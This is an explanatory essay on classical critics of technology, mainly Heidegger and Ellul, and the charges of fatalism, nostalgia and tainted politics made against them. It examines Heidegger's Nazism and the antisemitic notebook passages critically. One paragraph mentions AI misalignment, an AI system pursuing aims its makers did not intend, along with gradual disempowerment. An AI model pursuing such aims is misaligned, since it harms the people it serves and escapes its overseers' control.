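# Objections to philosophical critics of technology: fatalism, nostalgia and reactionary politics

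## The critics, their claims and the charges against them

Philosophy of technology asks what technology is, what drives its development and how it changes human life. Between the First World War and the end of the 1970s, some of its most widely read authors judged modern technology as a whole, including its machines, methods and habits of mind. They concluded that technology escapes human control and harms the people who depend on it. The main classical critics are Oswald Spengler, Martin Heidegger, Jacques Ellul, Herbert Marcuse and Hans Jonas. Albert Borgmann, who wrote a little later, took up many of their questions but gave milder answers.

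Philosophers, sociologists and historians have answered philosophical critics of technology with the same few accusations for decades. They call the critics fatalistic, nostalgic, anti-democratic or empirically vague, and they point to Heidegger's membership of the Nazi party. The evidence for each accusation differs from critic to critic, so a reader may accept one against Heidegger and reject it against Ellul.

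### Six critics of technology

Oswald Spengler (1880–1936) became famous with *The Decline of the West*, published in two volumes in 1918 and 1922. The historian David Engels explains in *Oswald Spengler and the Decline of the West* that Spengler believed every high culture grows, ages and dies like an organism, and that the West had been in a late, rigid stage of technology, empire and mass society since Napoleon. In *Man and Technics* (1931), Spengler extended this outlook to the history of tools, arguing that human beings built an artificial world in defiance of nature and that the builder "has become the slave of his creature".

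Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) made his name with *Being and Time* (1927), an inquiry into what it means for anything to be. He published his best-known essay on technology, *The Question Concerning Technology*, in 1954. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, he regarded technology's grip on modern society as a symptom of a mistaken attitude towards Being that had been growing for almost 25 centuries.

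Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) was a French sociologist who taught law at Bordeaux and was prominent in the French Reformed Church. His main work, *La technique* (1954), appeared in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. Elwell (2026), in *Technique and Control*, reports that the novelist Aldous Huxley recommended the French original to an American research centre. Ellul argued that the search for efficient means had spread from the factory to the state, the economy and private life, and that no one directed it any longer.

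Herbert Marcuse (1898–1979) studied with Heidegger from 1928 to 1932, fled Hitler's Germany and became a leading member of the Frankfurt School, a circle of social theorists who drew on Marx. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) he argued that advanced industrial society uses comfort and technical efficiency to absorb opposition. He had earlier used "technocracy" to mean a state in which efficiency displaces older standards such as the general welfare. Thomson (2000), in *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology*, treats how to democratize technocracy as the question that connects Marcuse's later work.

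Hans Jonas (1903–1993), another of Heidegger's students, left Germany in 1933. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) he argued that modern technology can harm people not yet born and the living world as a whole, and that decision-makers should therefore give forecasts of disaster more weight than promises of benefit. *The ‘Empirical’ in the Empirical Turn* (Bosschaert and Blok, 2022) places him among the writers of the 1970s and 1980s who began to shift their attention from technology in general towards concrete developments and possible remedies.

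Albert Borgmann (1937–2023), a German-born philosopher who taught in Montana, developed Heidegger's ideas in *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984). He described a "device paradigm", in which a technology delivers a good, such as warmth, and hides the work and skill behind it. Borgmann wanted people to centre their lives on activities that demand skill and attention, with devices in a supporting role.

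### Enframing: the power station and the bridge

Heidegger's essay starts from the ordinary view that technology is a human activity and a means to an end. He accepts this view as correct, but it fits a weather vane and a radar station equally well, so it cannot show what is new about modern technology. He proposes that technology is a way of "revealing", by which he means a way in which things appear to people as a certain kind of thing. A silversmith who makes a chalice for a religious rite, guided by the silver, the shape and the rite, brings into view something that was not there before. On Heidegger's account, modern technology also reveals things, but by demanding that nature supply energy for people to extract and store.

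Heidegger anticipates the objection that an old windmill also draws energy from nature. He answers that its sails depend on whatever wind happens to blow, and that the mill does not unlock energy from the air and store it. Miners, by contrast, dig out coal and stockpile it so that its heat is available on demand to make steam that will drive a factory.

The essay's best-known example is the Rhine. An old wooden bridge, which joined the banks for hundreds of years, was built into the river. A hydroelectric plant reverses this relation, because the river "is dammed up into the power plant". The water's pressure turns turbines, the turbines drive machines that generate current, and a network of cables carries the current away. In this chain, the Rhine counts as a supplier of water power. Heidegger imagines the objection that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape. He replies that perhaps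 it is, but only as a sight that the holiday industry keeps available for tour groups. He contrasts the dammed river with the Rhine in a hymn by the German poet Friedrich Hölderlin to show how much the word's meaning has changed.

Heidegger calls whatever stands ready in this way "standing-reserve". An airliner on a runway looks like any other object, but within the transport system it is stock, with every part ready for take-off. People can end up in the same position. Heidegger cites talk of "human resources" and of the supply of patients for a clinic, and describes a forester who walks the same path as his grandfather but now works, knowingly or not, for the timber and paper industries.

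Heidegger uses *Gestell*, translated as *enframing*, for the way of seeing behind all these cases, in which everything, including people, appears as a resource to be ordered and used. Enframing is not a machine or the sum of all machines, just as the essence of a tree is not itself a tree. Heidegger therefore thinks the main danger is that people will lose every other way of encountering the world and themselves, rather than that equipment will kill them. A river, for example, could then never again be to them what it was to Hölderlin. His argument depends on a claim about how things appear to people, which a count of dams or accidents could not prove or disprove by itself.

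### Ellul's definition of technique

Unlike Heidegger, who looks for a way of seeing, Ellul looks at methods. He uses *technique* to mean all the methods, in every field of activity, that people choose rationally for their efficiency, and machines are only one variety. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton, in his foreword to the English edition of Ellul's *The Technological Society*, defines the word as "any complex of standardized means for attaining a predetermined result". This definition covers a fixed procedure for interviewing job applicants as well as a lathe.

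Ellul reaches this breadth by rejecting narrower definitions. The anthropologist Marcel Mauss had tied technique to organized, traditional and mostly manual movements. Ellul (1954), in *The Technological Society*, objects that drawing up an economic plan is a technique but requires no particular movement. He adds that modern methods grow out of the methods just before them, too quickly for tradition to keep up. The economist Jean Fourastié had defined technical progress as growth in the volume of production from a fixed quantity of raw material or labour. Ellul cites surgery and the hydrogen bomb as triumphs of technique that have nothing to do with productivity. He also disagrees with the historian Arnold Toynbee, who thought an age of organization was about to succeed the age of technique. Ellul considers organization itself a technique, applied to people and offices, so he sees the supposed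 new age as an extension of the old one.

In *Technique and Control*, Elwell follows Ellul in naming three areas, besides machinery and intellectual tools, into which technique is expanding. Economic technique covers the organization of production, up to national planning. The technique of organization covers administration, courts and armies, for which the timely supply of food and ammunition matters at least as much as weapons. Human technique takes the individual as its object and includes advertising, propaganda, teaching methods and medicine. The procedure is much the same in all three areas. A specialist analyses the problem, compares the available means by cost and chance of success, and recommends the most efficient. Calculation replaces the custom, religious belief or instinct by which people used to decide.

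Ellul describes a technical civilization that nobody planned and that, in Merton's summary, pursues "continually improved means to carelessly examined ends". He goes further and calls technique autonomous, one of six characteristics he ascribes to its modern form. Most of his opponents refuse to move from a definition of technique to a claim about who or what controls it.

### Feenberg's two questions and four positions

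Later writers often place these critics using a classification by Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher who studied with Marcuse in the late 1960s. *What Is Philosophy of Technology?* (Feenberg, 2003), a lecture to undergraduates in Japan, sorts theories of technology according to two questions.

One question is whether technology is neutral. Defenders of neutrality separate means from ends, as in the American slogan "guns do not kill people, people do", while their opponents hold that a technology brings a way of life with it. Feenberg concedes that no scientific study will find a purpose inside a device, but he points out that no scientific study of a banknote will find what makes it money either.

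The other question is whether people can control technology. Technology would be autonomous if its development followed its own laws. People would still do the inventing, but inventors and governments would carry out the next step without being able to choose a different one. The two answers to each question give four positions.

| | Technology follows its own laws | People can control technology |
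|---|---|---|
| **Technology is neutral** | Determinism | Instrumentalism |
| **Technology carries values** | Substantivism | Critical theory |

Instrumentalism is the everyday modern view that technology is a tool for whatever purposes its users have. Feenberg illustrates it with Meiji Japan, whose government expected to import Western machinery and keep traditional Japanese values. The machinery seemed to undermine those values, which appeared to support determinism, the view that technical advance drives history and that society must adapt to it. Determinism in this sense is usually optimistic. Marx and the post-war modernization theorists thought that technology served basic human needs and that its advance was therefore progress.

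Substantivism keeps the idea that technology runs its own course but drops the optimism. Feenberg explains it by contrasting money, which seems to serve any way of life, with religion, which commits its followers to a particular one. Substantivists think technology resembles religion because a society that adopts technology ends up serving efficiency and power, whatever it wanted before. Feenberg names Heidegger as the most famous substantivist, and in *From Essentialism to Constructivism* he adds Ellul. Thomson disputes this classification of Heidegger and argues that Feenberg exaggerates Heidegger's fatalism.

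Feenberg's own position is the fourth, critical theory. He agrees with the substantivists that technology carries values, but holds that those values vary with design and that people can change them democratically. He compares efficiency to the picture frames in a museum, which set a boundary for every painting without determining its content.

In his chart, Feenberg uses "determinism" only for the optimistic version, which treats technology as neutral, but he remarks that most substantivists are determinists as well. Opponents who accuse Ellul or Heidegger of technological determinism mean the broader view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it.

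### The five charges

The objections to the classical critics come down to five:

- The charge of tainted politics is that Heidegger's Nazism and Spengler's contempt for equality and democracy shaped what they wrote about technology and discredit it.
- The charge of fatalism or determinism is that the critics portray technology as a power beyond human choice and so leave people nothing to do except submit or wait for rescue.
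- The charge of nostalgia is that they measure the present against an idealized past of peasants and craftsmen and ignore how hard that life was.
- The charge of vagueness is that they discuss "Technology" in the abstract, never particular technologies in use, so that evidence can hardly count for or against them.
- The charge of failed prediction is that the ruin they foretold has not come, while technology has brought benefits they did not expect.

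Reviewers often use the single word "pessimism" for several of these charges. Elwell quotes examples from the reception of Ellul. In 1965, Rupert Hall called him a "prophet of disaster" and complained that he listed the harms of technique and none of its benefits. Howard Falk, in the same year, found him too pessimistic and objected to the claim that technique had escaped human control. Hall's complaint is about the balance of Ellul's evidence and Falk's is about human agency, so a reply to one would not answer the other.

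The charges also apply unevenly to the six authors. The political charge applies most strongly to Heidegger and Spengler. In *Man and Technics*, Spengler wrote of a natural distinction between people born to command and people born to serve, though he despised Hitler's movement and publicly criticized it in 1933. The charge hardly applies to Marcuse, who spent the last years of the war working on American government studies of how to remove the roots of Nazism. Fatalism is the standard complaint against Spengler, Heidegger and Ellul, but it fits Jonas much less well, since his book is a call to take responsibility.

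The same disputes now surround artificial intelligence. Some people warn of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims other than those its makers or users intended. Others warn of gradual disempowerment, in which institutions come to need people less and people lose influence without any sudden takeover. A third worry is that competition between companies and between states drives development along a path that none of them would choose alone. These fears resemble Spengler's idea of a maker enslaved by his creation and Ellul's idea of a civilization that nobody planned. Sceptics call people who warn about AI doomsayers, fatalists and Luddites, after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and Ellul's reviewers used much the same words about him. Elwell connects AI to Ellul directly when he lists general artificial intelligence among the advances that will strengthen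 the organizations Ellul described. A writer who borrows from Ellul in this way also has to answer the objections to Ellul, but one who reaches a similar warning by a different route may not have to, depending on which parts of the older arguments the objections actually weaken.

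## Heidegger's Nazism and his critique of technology

The charge of tainted politics rests on a large body of documents, most of them about Heidegger. No serious scholar now denies that he joined the Nazi party and supported it enthusiastically. Scholars disagree about whether his account of technology grew out of that commitment or turned against it. After the war, Heidegger claimed that his warnings about technology had been a criticism of the regime. Readers can now check this claim against letters, manuscripts and notebooks that have come out since his death.

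### The rectorate and party membership

Heidegger became rector of the University of Freiburg on 21 April 1933, less than three months after Hitler took office, and joined the Nazi Party on 1 May (Emily Stewart Long, *Richard Wolin’s Heidegger in Ruins*, Logos). As rector he worked to bring the university into line with the new government's policies. In November 1933 he told students that "the Führer alone is the present and future German reality and its law" (quoted by Peter Gordon in The New York Review of Books, 2014).

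Heidegger's support for Nazism went beyond speeches. When the Bavarian culture ministry asked for his opinion of Richard Hönigswald, a Munich philosopher from a Jewish family, he called Hönigswald's appointment there a scandal. Fuchs quotes the letter in *Martin Heidegger’s Anti-Semitism* (2015) and notes that Hönigswald lost his chair in September 1933 under the law that barred Jews from public service. Kellerer reports in *Philosophy or Messianism?* (2019) that Heidegger used his office in the spring of 1934 to obtain a professorship in racial teaching and hereditary biology from the education ministry.

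Heidegger also taught Nazi themes as philosophy. In a 1933–34 lecture course, he told students that a people must find its enemy, who may have settled in its "innermost root", and prepare an attack aimed at "total extermination". In a seminar that winter, he said that the nature of German space might never become apparent to "a Semitic nomad". Gordon cites both passages in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

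Heidegger resigned as rector in April 1934, after a year in office, and by the summer of 1936 the authorities had him under surveillance. He stayed in the Nazi party until it ceased to exist in 1945, although his defenders have treated the resignation as a break with Nazism. Kellerer argues that he could have left, since the historian Jürgen Falter found that 750,000 members handed back their cards between 1925 and 1945. That figure includes the years before Hitler came to power, when leaving carried no risk, so it is weak evidence of what a famous professor would have risked in 1938. Heidegger's behaviour after 1945 is better evidence of whether he broke with Nazism. He never apologised in public, though he is said to have told a student that the rectorate was the greatest stupidity of his life.

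### "Inner truth and greatness"

In his summer 1935 lecture course, *Introduction to Metaphysics*, Heidegger dismissed the works then circulating as the philosophy of National Socialism, saying they had nothing to do with "the inner truth and greatness of this movement". When he published the course in 1953, the text included a parenthesis explaining these words as "the encounter between global technology and modern man". Jürgen Habermas, then a student in his twenties, protested in a newspaper that Heidegger was reissuing praise of Nazism from eighteen years earlier.

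The purpose of Heidegger's parenthesis depends on when he wrote it. If he wrote it in 1935, he already thought Nazism was important because of its relation to technology. If he wrote it in 1953, he was reinterpreting an old endorsement at a time when a remark about technology would embarrass him less than one about Hitler.

Heidegger always insisted on the earlier date. In a 1966 interview with the magazine *Der Spiegel*, published only after his death, he said that the parenthesis had been in his manuscript. An editorial note in the collected edition likewise traces such parentheses to an original draft. According to First of the Month's *On Richard Wolin’s “Heidegger in Ruins”*, the intellectual historian Richard Wolin objects that the words are not in the lecture manuscript and that the draft has disappeared from the archive.

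Other testimony also points to 1953. Kellerer (2014) reports in *Rewording the Past* that Heidegger's assistant, Rainer Marten, contradicted him. Fuchs recounts that Petra Jaeger, who edited the volume for the collected works, examined a proof sheet from 1953 and wrote that she had good grounds to suspect that Heidegger inserted the parenthesis at that stage. Gordon, in The New York Review of Books, states flatly that he added it in secret. The matter looks worse for Heidegger because, while he was preparing the book, Hartmut Buchner suggested that he add an explanation of the passage, and he refused, saying this would be historical falsification. Without the missing page nobody can prove when he wrote the parenthesis, but the evidence favours 1953.

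Whatever its date, the parenthesis does little for Heidegger. Silvio Vietta, one of his defenders, has read "greatness" as a word for something monstrous, the rule of calculating reason, which would make the sentence a criticism of Nazism. Heidegger's other uses of such language do not fit this reading. In a notebook entry from autumn 1932 he called National Socialism "a barbaric principle" and found its possible greatness in that barbarity. In the *Spiegel* interview he still thought that Nazism had moved in a satisfactory direction in its relation to technology. Nor was the praise in 1935 an isolated slip. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, the philosopher Julia Ireland discovered that an editorial error had concealed an earlier reference to the "inner truth of National Socialism" in Heidegger's 1934–35 lectures on the poet Hölderlin.

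### The claim of hidden resistance

Heidegger's main evidence for his supposed resistance was a lecture of 9 June 1938 on the modern age and its picture of the world. In December 1945 he told the chairman of Freiburg's denazification committee that he had warned in this lecture against surrendering the sciences to technology, and that the party had understood the attack. In *Rewording the Past*, Kellerer compares the text Heidegger published in 1950 with the manuscript.

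The 1950 version ends with a series of appendices, which Heidegger said he wrote at the time of the lecture but did not deliver. The last and longest contains the only open criticism of Nazism. In it Heidegger puts the person of the Enlightenment, who trusts in reason, on the same level as the person who breeds himself as a race and sets out to dominate the earth by technical means. Kellerer found no trace of this appendix in the original manuscript. She also shows that Heidegger misdescribed the reaction to the lecture. He said that nobody at the university had defended him against a mocking article in a local Nazi paper, but the Nazi lecturers' league had protested repeatedly on behalf of a "party comrade and pioneer of National Socialism".

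Her findings mean the lecture cannot serve as proof of resistance, but they do not show that Heidegger invented his criticism of Nazi technology after the war. In a 1939 notebook, which no censor or committee was meant to see, he wrote that racial breeding came from machination, his term in that decade for the total technical organisation of the world. So he connected Nazi racial policy with technology while the regime was still in power. He objected that the regime had become too technical in spirit, and he did so without sympathy for the people the policy threatened.

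Heidegger did not reject machines either. In *Philosophy or Messianism?*, Kellerer collects passages in which he criticises the "idolatry of technology" but wants Germans to master its essence. In the summer of 1941, as German tanks entered the Soviet Union, he wrote that only a humanity that did not shrink from extreme self-assertion was strong enough to submit to that essence. She compares this outlook with "reactionary modernism", the historian Jeffrey Herf's term for hostility to the Enlightenment combined with enthusiasm for modern machinery. Her evidence weakens the picture of the wartime Heidegger as a gentle defender of the countryside, and the view that releasement, the calm attitude towards devices that he later recommended, was his position all along.

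### The Bremen sentence

In December 1949 Heidegger gave four lectures in Bremen, the second titled "Das Ge-Stell" ("enframing"). Guzzi points out in a *review of Bremen and Freiburg Lectures* that much of Heidegger's published essay on technology comes from this lecture and the next, "The Danger".

Like the essay, the lecture contrasts the peasant, who once entrusted his seed to the forces of growth and looked after it, with modern agriculture, which demands output from the soil as mining demands coal. In the excerpt in For Work / Against Work, an online collection, Heidegger goes on to say that farming is now an industry run with machines, "in essence the same" as producing corpses in the Nazi death camps and their gas chambers. He also equates it with blockading and starving countries and with producing hydrogen bombs.

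Heidegger reworked the lecture for a new audience in November 1953 and published it in 1954. The essay keeps the remark that agriculture is now a mechanised food industry but omits the comparison with the camps. The original appeared only in 1994, eighteen years after his death, in volume 79 of the collected works. In an exchange of letters with Gordon, a reader named Bruce Heinly points out that Heidegger did not delete the sentence from the Bremen manuscript, which his editors printed intact. Gordon agrees, but adds that nobody has established why the comparison is missing from the essay. Heidegger may have suppressed it because he foresaw the outrage, or dropped it during a long revision.

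Heidegger's admirers can defend the sentence by pointing to how he uses the word "essence". For him, the essence of technology is a way in which things appear, so "in essence the same" need not mean equally bad. On this reading, he is saying that the modern farm and the death camp both treat what comes into them as material to be processed. That description fits the camps to some extent, since administrators there did process people as material.

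Gordon's objections survive this defence. Heidegger never uses the word "murder", and "fabrication of corpses", as Gordon translates the phrase, sounds like a machine running and leaves out the people who did the killing. The comparison with mechanised farming also obscures the difference between killing people and feeding them, since such farming keeps alive millions who would otherwise starve.

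Heidegger had made a similar comparison two years earlier. Marcuse, his former student, wrote to ask why he had never publicly denounced the Nazis. Heidegger answered in January 1948 that the Allies had treated East Germans as the regime had treated Jews. Marcuse replied that Heidegger was equating the annihilation of millions with the forced relocation of people who had suffered nothing of the kind. Heidegger drew the comparison in the letter to excuse Germany, and in the lecture he presented a similar one as philosophy.

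### Machination in the Black Notebooks

From 1931 until the early 1970s Heidegger wrote down his thoughts in what are now called the Black Notebooks, after their black oilcloth covers. He wanted them published at the end of his collected works. The first three volumes, covering 1931 to 1941, came out in 2014. His son Hermann, who oversaw the edition, told a newspaper that remarks about Jews take up only three of some 1,250 pages. The placement of these remarks matters more than their number, because several occur in the middle of Heidegger's reflections on machination.

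Around 1938 Heidegger wrote that a "tenacious aptitude for calculating and profiteering" was perhaps the oldest form of "the gigantic", his term for much the same thing as machination. He called this aptitude the basis of the Jews' "worldlessness". In 1939 he attributed what he saw as the growth of Jewish power to the modern development of Western metaphysics, which he said had allowed an "empty rationality" and a talent for calculation to spread.

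In another entry from 1939, he wrote that Jews, with their "marked gift for calculation", had lived by "the principle of race" for longer than anyone else, and that this was why they resisted its unrestricted use. He added that racial breeding comes from machination, not from life itself, and that it uproots every people by forcing all of them into the same arrangement. In 1941 he wrote that the role of world Judaism was not a racial question but a metaphysical one, about what kind of humanity, "utterly unattached", could make the uprooting of everything from being its task in world history. That summer he also wrote that world Jewry, spurred on by emigrants, avoided the fighting while Germans sacrificed their best blood.

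The published record may still be incomplete. According to Logos, Peter Trawny, the editor of the notebooks, disclosed only in 2014 that Heidegger's literary executors had pressed him to leave out antisemitic remarks. One, from around 1939, suggested that scholars should inquire into world Jewry's predisposition to "planetary criminality". It was missing from a volume published in 1998.

### From calculation to "self-annihilation"

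Heidegger's critique of technology and his antisemitism are connected by the idea of calculation. He describes machination as a condition in which people recognise as real only what they can calculate, plan and arrange, and so lose their ties to a place and a history. His usual account of how this condition developed does not depend on any claim about Jews. It starts with the Greeks. He argues that Plato and his successors forgot the question of being, and that this eventually led to modern science and technology.

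Heidegger then adds a stereotype from outside the theory, the old prejudice that Jews are good with money and calculation and belong nowhere. Since he also treats calculation and rootlessness as the marks of machination, Jews come to seem like its embodiment. This explains how he could call the question of their role metaphysical, because he kept the prejudice but based it on the history of being instead of biology.

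When Heidegger puts "Jewish" in quotation marks, he uses the name of a people for a way of thinking, that of technical ordering in general. Carman (2016), reviewing Trawny's *Heidegger and the Myth of a Jewish World Conspiracy* under the same title, concludes that American capitalism and Soviet communism both counted as "Jewish" in this sense, and that by the late 1930s Nazism did too.

Heidegger treated racial breeding as a product of machination, and machination as "Jewish", which implied that Nazis who persecuted Jews were acting on a "Jewish" principle. He could therefore write during the war of a "self-annihilation" in which the "Jewish" fights against the Jewish. Gordon calls Heidegger's reasoning about the race principle a spectacular case of blaming the victims. Carman does not think that Heidegger literally held the murdered responsible for their deaths, but finds it shameful that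 he invented an essence, named it after real people and then wrote as if the two belonged together.

Scholars dispute whether Heidegger saw Jews as the cause of machination or only as people who embodied it and profited from it. Gordon holds that he took their supposed talent for calculation as a sign of the West's decline, and Carman adds that on Heidegger's own account Jewish culture cannot have been the source of calculative thinking. Kellerer disagrees, citing a 1932 lecture course in which he taught that a Christianity shaped by Judaism and Rome had distorted Greek philosophy, and a notebook entry from about 1942 in which he called Jewry the "principle of destruction" in the age of metaphysics.

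Fuchs points to a related passage in *Contributions to Philosophy*, which Heidegger wrote between 1936 and 1938. It derives the rule of reason from Christianity and Christianity from Judaism. However, the German sentence begins with the word for "insofar as", so Heidegger may only have been trying out this line of thought. Together, the passages show that he sometimes gave Jews a causal role through Christianity, although the account he gave most often begins in Greece. This matters because the antisemitic passages can be removed without changing the theory's structure only if the theory starts with Plato rather than with a Jewish corruption of Greek thought.

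### Rival readings

The French philosopher Emmanuel Faye takes the most sweeping position, arguing in *Heidegger: The Introduction of Nazism into Philosophy* that Heidegger's work is Nazi doctrine presented as philosophy, and that libraries should move it from their philosophy shelves to the archives of Nazism. He brought little-known seminar transcripts to many readers, and even Gordon, his harshest reviewer, accepts that they prove Heidegger's zeal for Nazism.

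Gordon objects to how Faye extends the charge of Nazism from Heidegger himself to all of his work. Faye gives *Being and Time* about three pages and reads its criticism of the isolated individual as preparation for the Nazi idea of the people. He does not explain why the same book complains so bitterly about conformity. Elsewhere he relies on association, inferring Heidegger's views from those of a colleague's allies, and he even suggests that Heidegger may have written a speech for Hitler. Gordon thinks such claims weaken a strong case.

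Johannes Fritsche reads *Being and Time* more closely than Faye's book does. In a 1999 study and a later German version, he argued that Heidegger's thought was already radically National Socialist in 1927, citing its talk of the shared destiny of a people as a main piece of evidence. In The New York Review of Books, Gordon grants that these pages share the mood of the German right but denies that they led directly to 1933. Heidegger's letters partly support Fritsche. In 1929 Heidegger warned an official about the "growing Jewification" of German intellectual life, which proves that his prejudice was older than Hitler's government but does not show what the argument of *Being and Time* entails.

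Kellerer tries to close this gap by reading Heidegger's language as code. She argues that words such as "soil", "rootless" and "profiteers" carried an antisemitic meaning that German readers of the 1920s would have caught. She is persuasive where she can document how people used a word, as with "racketeering" in 1923, when antisemites blamed Jews for the inflation. Her method is less reliable when she uses it to reverse the plain sense of a text. Heidegger wrote around 1946 of the "horrors" of National Socialism, and Kellerer suggests that he was hinting at slander against the Nazis, because Nazi propaganda had used the same word for foreign lies. On this way of reading, it is hard to say what would count as a real condemnation.

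In a 2015 article, the American Heidegger scholar Thomas Sheehan accused Faye of misquoting and misrepresenting Heidegger. Its title asked whether Faye had introduced fraud into philosophy. Fritsche and two other allies of Faye replied, and Sheehan answered them in 2016 in a reply whose title asked whether Heidegger should be burned. Kellerer complains that Sheehan insulted his opponents, for example by writing that one of them was "working the streets" for Faye. Errors in Faye's quotations would weaken his reading of the disputed texts, above all *Being and Time*. They would not affect the evidence from the lecture on exterminating the enemy or the notebook entries on calculation, since anyone can read those in Heidegger's collected works.

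Wolin takes a position between Faye and Heidegger's defenders. In *Heidegger in Ruins* (2023) he argues that Heidegger's commitment to Nazism was deep and outlasted the rectorate, and that editors have tampered with the texts to hide it. Still, he does not want philosophers to abandon Heidegger, and he borrows Nietzsche's image of a ruined building whose bricks others can reuse. He places Heidegger among the "conservative revolutionaries", the right-wing authors of the 1920s who wanted national renewal and despised liberal democracy. Johnson's *The Tragedy of the Political* (2023) uses the same background to explain both why Heidegger welcomed Nazism and why it later disappointed him.

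Faye rejects the label in a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He objects that many of these writers distrusted Hitler and that the regime murdered some of them, whereas Heidegger admired Hitler. He adds that the historian Armin Mohler built up the idea of a "conservative revolution" after the war to separate such figures from Nazism. His objection has weight for the comparison with Spengler, who publicly criticised Hitler's movement the year Heidegger joined it.

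Trawny and Carman come closest to the question of technology. Trawny calls Heidegger's prejudice "being-historical" antisemitism, meaning that Jews have a role in Heidegger's history of how the West has understood being. His book asks how far this antisemitism has "contaminated" the philosophy. Carman replies that Trawny never explains how it differs from the ordinary kind. He compares the phrase to "Cubist misogyny", which joins a style of painting to an unrelated common prejudice. In Carman's view, Heidegger attached a familiar stereotype to an original line of thought about calculation. Carman also objects to the word "contamination", since nobody would drink even slightly contaminated water. Trawny dropped the metaphor in the afterword to his second edition.

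Carman is right that the theory does not imply the stereotype, but his comparison understates how well the two fit. Cubism has no particular connection to misogyny, whereas Heidegger's theory opposes rooted peasants to rootless calculation, and antisemites already described Jews as rootless and calculating. Heidegger himself applied this stereotype to Jews in notebooks that he chose to publish. Trawny's term describes this fit, even if it does not explain it.

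### What the documents decide

The documents show that Heidegger's antisemitism was not separate from his philosophy, because he used his philosophical terms to express it. His claim that his critique of technology was disguised resistance to Nazism is also untenable, because he altered the text on which he based it and went on hoping that Germany would master technology's essence. It remains unclear from the documents whether *Being and Time* was already a political book, or whether the parenthesis of 1953 and the missing comparison of 1954 were deliberate deceptions.

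They also leave open how much of this carries over into the account of enframing that most people read today. The 1954 essay keeps the themes of calculation and uprooting and the contrast between peasant and industry, but it mentions no Jews, and no step in its argument depends on a claim about them. A reader can therefore accept the essay's description of the dammed Rhine and reject everything Heidegger wrote about Jews, provided that a theory can be separated from its author's reasons for holding it.

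The Bremen sentence is harder to set aside because it does not depend on antisemitism or support for Hitler. Anyone who describes farms and death camps only by how they order their material will find them alike. Someone who uses the idea of enframing can avoid Heidegger's conclusion by adding that it describes only one feature of a practice, and that the practice must be judged morally on other grounds. Heidegger did not add this. He regarded enframing as the supreme danger and thought the differences between technologies mattered little by comparison.

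## When an author's politics count against a theory

Heidegger's defenders often answer the evidence about his politics by accusing his critics of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by its origin instead of the reasons for it. The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel described the fallacy in their 1934 textbook *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method*. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, dates the term to the 1920s or 1930s and notes that it originally meant confusing the logical structure of a scientific theory with the theory's history. Logic teachers now apply it to beliefs of every kind.

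They reason that whether a belief is true depends on its content. The belief that the cat is on the mat is true if the cat is on the mat, whether the believer is a priest or a convict, and whether he formed the belief by looking or after a blow to the head. Similarly, a politician may support gun control only to please her voters, but her motive doesn't show whether gun control is a good idea.

In 1938 Hans Reichenbach, whom the Nazis had driven from his post in Berlin, gave its standard form to the rule that a scientist's background has no bearing on whether a hypothesis is sound. He distinguished the context of discovery, in which a physicist hits on a theorem, from the context of justification, in which the physicist shows colleagues how the facts support it. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, cites the philosopher Ronald Giere's suggestion that Reichenbach had a political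 purpose. Under this rule, nobody can divide science into "Jewish" and "Aryan" branches. Heidegger divided thought in much this way when he used "Jewish" as a name for calculative thinking. His defenders rely on a rule that he did not follow himself, though that does not make the rule wrong.

### Reductio ad Hitlerum

Leo Strauss, a German-Jewish political philosopher who emigrated to the United States, gave the best-known variety of the fallacy its mock-Latin name, *reductio ad Hitlerum*. In *Natural Right and History* (1953), he wrote that showing that a view "happens to have been shared by Hitler" does not refute it. A columnist in The New Criterion, a conservative American magazine, complains that people use the fallacy mostly against conservatives, because they, like Hitler, believe in the family, the nation and military strength.

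The Fallacy Files' *The Hitler Card* describes a version that condemns a person instead of an idea, in which someone is judged as bad as Hitler for accepting an idea he accepted. Both versions are guilt by association, and both fail because Hitler held many beliefs that decent people also hold. Heidegger's connection to Nazism is direct, since he was a party member. The fallacy is a greater danger when critics turn to people who learned from him or who only share his dislike of power stations.

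Strauss thought that Heidegger's politics were connected to his philosophy, but that the only important question was whether the philosophy was true. He had heard Heidegger teach in 1922 and still thought him the only great thinker of the age when he lectured on him in Chicago in 1956. In that lecture, published as *Existentialism* (1995), Strauss said that Heidegger's Nazism was not just an error of judgement by a man who lived far above politics. Attentive readers of *Being and Time* could see the kinship in its contempt for reasonableness and its praise of resoluteness. Even so, Strauss thought that refusing to read Heidegger would be the most stupid response possible. He believed that democracy faced dangers from within for which its official champions had not prepared it, and he wanted its supporters to listen even to its enemies if they were serious thinkers.

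He then weakened his position by adding that perhaps only great thinkers are competent to judge great thinkers. If so, ordinary readers cannot check Heidegger's teaching and have to take it on trust, which gives them every reason to ask how good Heidegger's judgement was.

### Three cases in which origins are evidence

When a claim rests on someone's word, listeners have to consider that person's honesty and judgement, because they have little else to go on. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher of science Maarten Boudry imagines a friend who says that the CIA is tapping his phone. Anyone who learns that the friend suffers from persecutory delusions will stop taking the story seriously, although the CIA could still be listening.

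An author's politics also matter when the objectionable belief is one of the theory's premises. Suppose an economist defends low wages on the ground that one race is lazier than another. A reader can reject the argument by rejecting that premise, without knowing anything about the economist's life. This is a criticism of the argument's content rather than its origins, but biography helps readers find the premise. Someone who knows that an author was antisemitic will look more carefully at what he means by "rootless".

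In the remaining case, the author would have held the belief whether or not it was true. Boudry's example is the Ouija board. People rest their hands on a glass, and it moves from letter to letter, spelling words that nobody intended. Psychologists explain this by tiny muscle movements that the sitters don't notice. Since the glass would move whether or not spirits exist, the sitters' experience gives them no reason to believe in spirits. An explanation of this kind discredits a belief only if the cause of the belief has no connection with its truth. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory causes his belief and is also a good reason for it.

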